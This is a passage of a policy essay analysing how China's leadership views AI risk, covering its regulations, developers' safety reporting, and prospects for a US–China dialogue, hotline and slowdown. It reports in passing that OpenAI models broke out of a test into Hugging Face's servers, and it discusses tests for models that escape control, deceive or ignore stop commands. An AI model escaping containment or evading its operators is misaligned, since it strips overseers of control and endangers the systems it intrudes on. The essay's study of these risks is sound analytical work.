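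A post by jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but adds that the passage may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Even so, *Qiushi*'s editors would be unlikely to print such a sentence if they thought the leadership would object, so its publication shows that Party members are now allowed to discuss AI as a threat to human survival. The passage doesn't establish that Xi believes this. Qing quotes him several times in the essay, but not in support of that sentence.

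On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website published two extracts from the essay, one repeating the survival passage word for word and the other repeating the remedies. The editors left out the whole middle section, on the failings of international institutions. Each extract ends with a link to the full essay, so the purpose may have been only publicity, but the editors could easily have cut the survival passage if they had regretted publishing it.

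### What the state requires of companies

The government's plans and rules are a better test of its priorities, because they require it to give something up. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026), by Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, describes the two legal texts in the table.

| Measure | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | National plan with targets | Use of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
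| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Law | Research, computing power, ethics, and monitoring of AI risks |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidelines from the CAC and other agencies | Ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour |
| Supreme People's Court opinion, September 2026 | Guidance for judges | Liability for harm, including deepfakes and cloned voices |
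| Legislation on AI's full life cycle, announced autumn 2026 | None yet | Safety from development through to use |

The agent guidelines come closest to addressing the catastrophic scenario. Regulators listed "operational loss of control" among the risks and wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The law is much more general. Its AI clause both promotes and supervises the technology, and the new maximum fine of 10 million yuan applies to companies whose neglect of ordinary cybersecurity duties has especially serious results. The court opinion makes a system's degree of autonomy one factor in deciding who is liable, which could matter only after an agent has caused harm.

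According to Lee, a Chinese developer's most pressing legal worry is usually politically sensitive content, not a threshold for dangerous abilities. Developers' publication habits suggest the same. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Companies may give regulators information that they do not publish, but the figure shows that the state was not making them publish it.

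Several companies have recently done more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for frontier risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to check whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Thorbecke thinks debate abroad and pressure at home both contributed. Chinese standards allow developers to commission such outside assessments but don't require them to, and a requirement would be a much stronger sign of official alarm.

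The promised legislation could change this. In November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Taken literally, that would cover how companies train and test models as well as how they offer them to the public. The promise is also notable because Lee counts the commission among the agencies whose main job is to spread AI quickly. But the Central Committee had already promised a safety oversight system in July 2024, and officials were still announcing plans more than two years later.

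### Adoption and open models

Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI Plus is China's biggest AI policy of recent years and that Xi thinks AI can improve a huge range of industries. He said Americans tend to judge each development by whether artificial general intelligence is near, but China's leaders have not started from the conclusion that it is. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, disagrees, arguing that the plan has two inseparable aims, breakthroughs at the frontier and use across the economy, and that Beijing wants to bind general-purpose systems to Party rule from the start.

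According to Sheehan, leaders have not thought of runaway machines as an urgent problem. If Jamestown is right, they are seeking the kind of system that the Framework warns about, and expect to keep it under control. The adoption targets are consistent with either view. They are harder to reconcile with the May guidelines, because the cabinet wants agents in use almost everywhere by 2030 while regulators are warning that agents may get out of control. Officials could hold both positions if they believe they can manage the agents, but the targets do suggest that they don't expect a catastrophe in the next few years.

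The government also continues to support open models. Part of its argument is that they help security, because anyone can inspect them and use them for defence. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into, found a Chinese open model more useful for investigating the attack than restricted American ones, according to The Straits Times. But anyone can also remove an open model's safeguards, which is one of the dangers Sheehan and Singer found in version 2.0 of the Framework. In July, regulators were considering limits on foreign access, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, but these would not address a model that escaped control inside China.

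### Whose control?

Lee makes the best case that "safety" in China mainly means stability and political control. She argues that Americans debate how to balance speed with safety, while the Chinese debate how to balance it with control. The Party's immediate fear is that AI will weaken its command of information, data and social order. She accepts that some Chinese officials and scientists work on frontier risks, but says they have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. Public military doctrine also shows little support for restraint. When Xi calls for "human control", she asks whose control he means. Colville of the China Media Project likewise argues, against Sheehan, that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

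Most of the state's conduct supports Lee's argument. Its binding rules are strongest on content, its security minister put political security first, and its largest AI programme is about adoption. Her argument explains the texts less well. Concern about stability can explain a rule on deepfakes, but not why standards experts wrote about an AI that copies itself and seeks power, or why *Qiushi* printed a warning about human survival.

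Thorbecke offers a reply that accepts most of Lee's evidence. She writes that a Party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines run wild if they could threaten its grip on power. On this view, the Party's wish to rule and its fear of runaway AI lead to the same precautions, and Xi could want AI that people can stop without sharing Western ideas about existential risk.

Thorbecke's argument is persuasive about motive, but having a reason to prevent something doesn't mean believing it could happen soon. Some influential people in China think the danger is still some way off. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating, and said developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks". If the leadership thinks the same, it could take loss of control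 seriously as a future problem and still spend most of its effort on deepfakes and adoption today. Thorbecke also says little about a powerful AI that obeys the Party and harms other people.

The life-cycle legislation should help distinguish between these explanations. If it requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities and loss of control before release, political control over content could not explain that requirement. If it mostly extends the existing rules on content, data and labelling, Lee's reading will look stronger.

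## What each reading means for US–China cooperation on AI safety

People who worry about AI safety often tell the American journalist Derek Thompson that America must slow down before someone builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Many of them also admitted to him that they were not experts on China. In *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, the host thinks a shorter version of this argument, "but China", ends about half of all American arguments over AI policy.

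Whether China would slow down depends partly on what Xi believes. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. A leader who thinks loss of control is unlikely faces that choice, and his promise to slow down is worth little unless someone can check it and punish cheating. A leader who fears loss of control would rather slow down if America does too, because he gains nothing by being first to build a machine nobody can control. But he may still race if he expects America to, because otherwise he would face both the danger and defeat, so his fear would make a deal possible but not necessarily likely.

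How much a country would lose by coming second also matters. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that a China with superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear forces and dominate the United States permanently. Sheehan doubts this, and says specialists in nuclear security find it very hard to believe. If they are right, slowing down is less dangerous for either country than Bessent's claim implies.

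The claim that America can't slow down alone is also too strong. Even Amodei, who called for limits on China's chips in his September essay, treated America's lead as room to slow down. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as "fast followers" who can build on American alignment and security work. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, though they might use the time to catch up.

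### What the two governments have agreed

The clearest and oldest agreement dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement, which both governments published, does not cover the many other ways a military could use AI around its nuclear forces, and it has no means of verification.

Even that took persistence. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first rebuffed the Americans because it was unhappy about export controls and the growing competition over AI. He says it changed its approach after realising that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that talking carried little risk. His account fits the view that China wants diplomatic standing, though it doesn't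 rule out a real concern about safety.

The Trump administration at first mocked AI safety. Gewirtz thinks it changed its mind in spring 2026 because of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities also alarmed China's security minister. Sheehan guessed at the time that the Americans, not the Chinese, were pushing to discuss AI at the May summit in Beijing. After the summit, the two countries agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI.

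Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. Neither government had seemed interested in a slowdown beforehand. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on 14 September, the day of the Chinese foreign ministry's "fear-mongering" remark, Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrails America needed were a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Yet on 26 September the two governments reached a consensus on a formal dialogue and planned its next session for November, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Axios reported that the American side also announced a channel for AI incidents. In May Sheehan had very low expectations of a hotline. He doubted that the two sides would really call each other when something went wrong, and the announcement doesn't show whether they would.

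The two sides' accounts differ most over their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November:

- **Trump** said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as quoted by jacquesthibs.
- **Bessent** told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
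- **China's official record**, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it Xi says the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions.

In the Chinese record of the meeting, Xi asked for cooperation on AI safety, but the two leaders did not necessarily agree on any. It says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, but it attributes the sentence on AI only to Xi. Still, he chose to raise human control of AI directly with the American president, in a short meeting that also had to cover trade, drugs and Taiwan.

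*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) finds little of substance in Trump's press conference. The rivalry continued, and in the week of the meeting the US Commerce Department announced new export controls on AI and semiconductors. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) calls these controls the most serious effort yet to close loopholes.

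### What talks could achieve

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", an approach designed for two governments that don't trust each other. Each country would test its own models and build its own safeguards for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would share limited information, mainly about emerging threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator. Officials would share this information in the government dialogue, and experts outside government could discuss less sensitive subjects.

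Learning to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. But nobody can measure those effects that precisely in advance, and he accepts that the talks may have to stick to general approaches to testing.

China and the United States could learn from each other. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks was nowhere near the American level. They had many government rules to comply with and did little voluntary testing beyond what those required, while American companies had few rules and put more effort into voluntary tests. But China has years of practice in registering models, testing them and writing technical standards without greatly slowing its industry.

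Sheehan also wants each government to know more about what the other is doing, because leaders who know nothing will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. He doesn't expect American officials to believe Chinese assurances, but he thinks they can usually tell from a long conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk. Such conversations would be useful, though they would reveal more about what Chinese experts understand than about how much weight Xi gives their advice.

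He rules out using the dialogue to trade Chinese safety measures for looser American chip controls, because a half-hearted concession wouldn't make anyone's models safe. He would welcome binding agreements but doesn't count on them, because he still thinks the rivalry probably makes them unattainable for now. He admits that his modest approach may not be enough if AI advances quickly.

Gewirtz also imagines a modest role for the leaders themselves, who would agree that AI matters and leave others to work out the details. Even this could help, since Chinese officials would find it easier to discuss testing with Americans once Xi had approved the subject. Gewirtz's main argument is that capability and vulnerability grow together, so neither country can make itself safe simply by winning.

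Gewirtz and Sheehan disagree about which dangers would interest Beijing. Sheehan suggested, calling the idea half-baked, that China worries less than America about foreign terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because it doesn't see itself as their target. Gewirtz replied that he couldn't think of a regime that plans more for catastrophe than the Party under Xi. He attributed its relative calm about AI-made biological weapons to assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. If he is right, a serious incident could change Chinese policy faster than years of dialogue.

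The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more hopeful about what China would accept. In a July 2026 memo, MIRI argues that China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on global AI governance. Besides Xi's statements, MIRI quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also cites Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos about "reckless competition among countries" and Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework as soon as possible.

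The memo is good evidence that China is willing to discuss the subject, but weaker evidence that it would accept limits. Some of the bleakest warnings in it come from scientists who don't decide policy, such as Yi Zeng, who told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The officials mostly ask for rules made through the United Nations, where many countries support China and the United States could not set the terms alone. Of the official remarks, only the nuclear statement commits China to a specific restriction on its own AI.

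### Slowdown as containment

Sceptics think Beijing will treat any call to slow down AI as a way of holding China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate are trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* (Palmer, 2026) adds that the two leaders have fundamentally different ideas about AI and how to regulate it.

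*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that China has rejected the idea of slowing AI development. In June and July, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. Some Chinese media covered this, but the government made no official statement. The attacks began only with Amodei's essay, and they overwhelmingly concerned how he talked about China. This supports the view that Beijing was objecting to his criticism of the Party and his call for chip controls, although its earlier silence doesn't mean it favored a slowdown.

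Sheehan and Zhuang say the mood among Chinese technical and policy people is sceptical, both of Amodei's motives and of whether a slowdown is feasible. But some influential policy figures told them privately that they were interested in a slowdown as one response to frontier risks. Sheehan and Zhuang don't name these figures, so it is hard to judge how close any of them are to Xi.

Distrust among developers may be harder to overcome. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, and writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Thompson hears much the same argument in America.

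Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. He wrote that Anthropic's permanent control of it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, outlets including state-owned media covered it sympathetically, and most commenters agreed with him. Zhang concludes that the Chinese group with the closest contact with American developers is starting to see them as driven only by hostility to China. The reaction suggests that American warnings about catastrophe may persuade fewer Chinese developers when they come from companies that also lobby for chip controls, though a viral post and its comments can't show how most of those developers feel.

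### What to expect under each reading

Xi could easily hold all three of the concerns that analysts attribute to him. But they would lead him to want different things from Washington, so what he would accept probably depends on which concern outweighs the others.

| Measure | Mainly loss of control | Mainly stability and misuse | Mainly diplomatic standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Wants it, and might report a Chinese model that escaped | Wants it for cyberattacks and dangerous fakes, but hides failures at home | Agrees readily, but may not answer in a crisis |
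| Shared safety methods | Tests for models that deceive or evade people | Tests for hacking and weapons knowledge, and tools to spot deepfakes | Visible exchanges, preferably through the UN or WAICO |
| Limits on military AI | Human control of nuclear weapons, then of other systems that could start or escalate a war | Human command of weapons, but few limits on cyber tools | Broad declarations without inspection |
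| Verified slowdown | Possible if America slows down too | Unlikely, though he might restrict particular uses | Unlikely, unless China gains chips or status |

A hotline makes sense under every reading. Suppose the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers had entered a Chinese company's network instead. Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether it was dealing with a runaway model or American spies. A leader who feared either would want a direct line to Washington. Lucy Luo of Carnegie argues that a hotline must fix the shortcomings of earlier US–China crisis channels. Fixing them matters most if Xi agreed to the hotline for show. China's use of the hotline could also provide evidence of its concern about loss of control. Voluntarily reporting that a Chinese model had escaped control would embarrass Beijing, so such a report would be much better evidence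 than another speech.

Some exchange of safety methods also remains possible, as long as it stays general. It is less clear which subject would be best to start with. Both governments worry about AI that finds software flaws, but discussing in detail how to test for it could expose what their own hackers can do. Discussing how to test whether a model stops when told to would reveal less, although a leader concerned mainly with stability might find it less urgent. *Qiushi* advises starting with subjects such as disaster relief, which would best suit a leader who wanted to be seen cooperating.

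The 2024 pledge on military AI is secure under all three readings. The Party doesn't want to give up command of its nuclear weapons, and the pledge makes China look responsible but requires it to give up little. Bessent's broader version could last too, mainly because it is so vague. An officer who approves a machine-generated list of targets is "involved" in the decision, even if he has ten seconds to read it. Stricter limits would be hard to verify, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose to fire.

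A verified slowdown is realistic only if Xi is seriously worried about loss of control and the United States is willing to take part. Trump dismissed the idea in September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium without losing America's edge over China. A Chinese adviser could therefore make the same argument Thompson hears, with the countries reversed. Inspectors would also need to know how many advanced chips each country had and what it was using them for. China would be reluctant to reveal chips its companies had smuggled in or computing power they rented abroad while Washington was trying to cut off both.

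Xi would have another reason to hesitate, because China is behind and a freeze would keep it there. He might want access to chips in return for slowing down, the trade Sheehan thinks American negotiators should refuse. Sheehan's objection makes sense for safety testing, which works only if developers take it seriously, but it is less convincing for a slowdown, which inspectors could in principle check whatever China's motives were.
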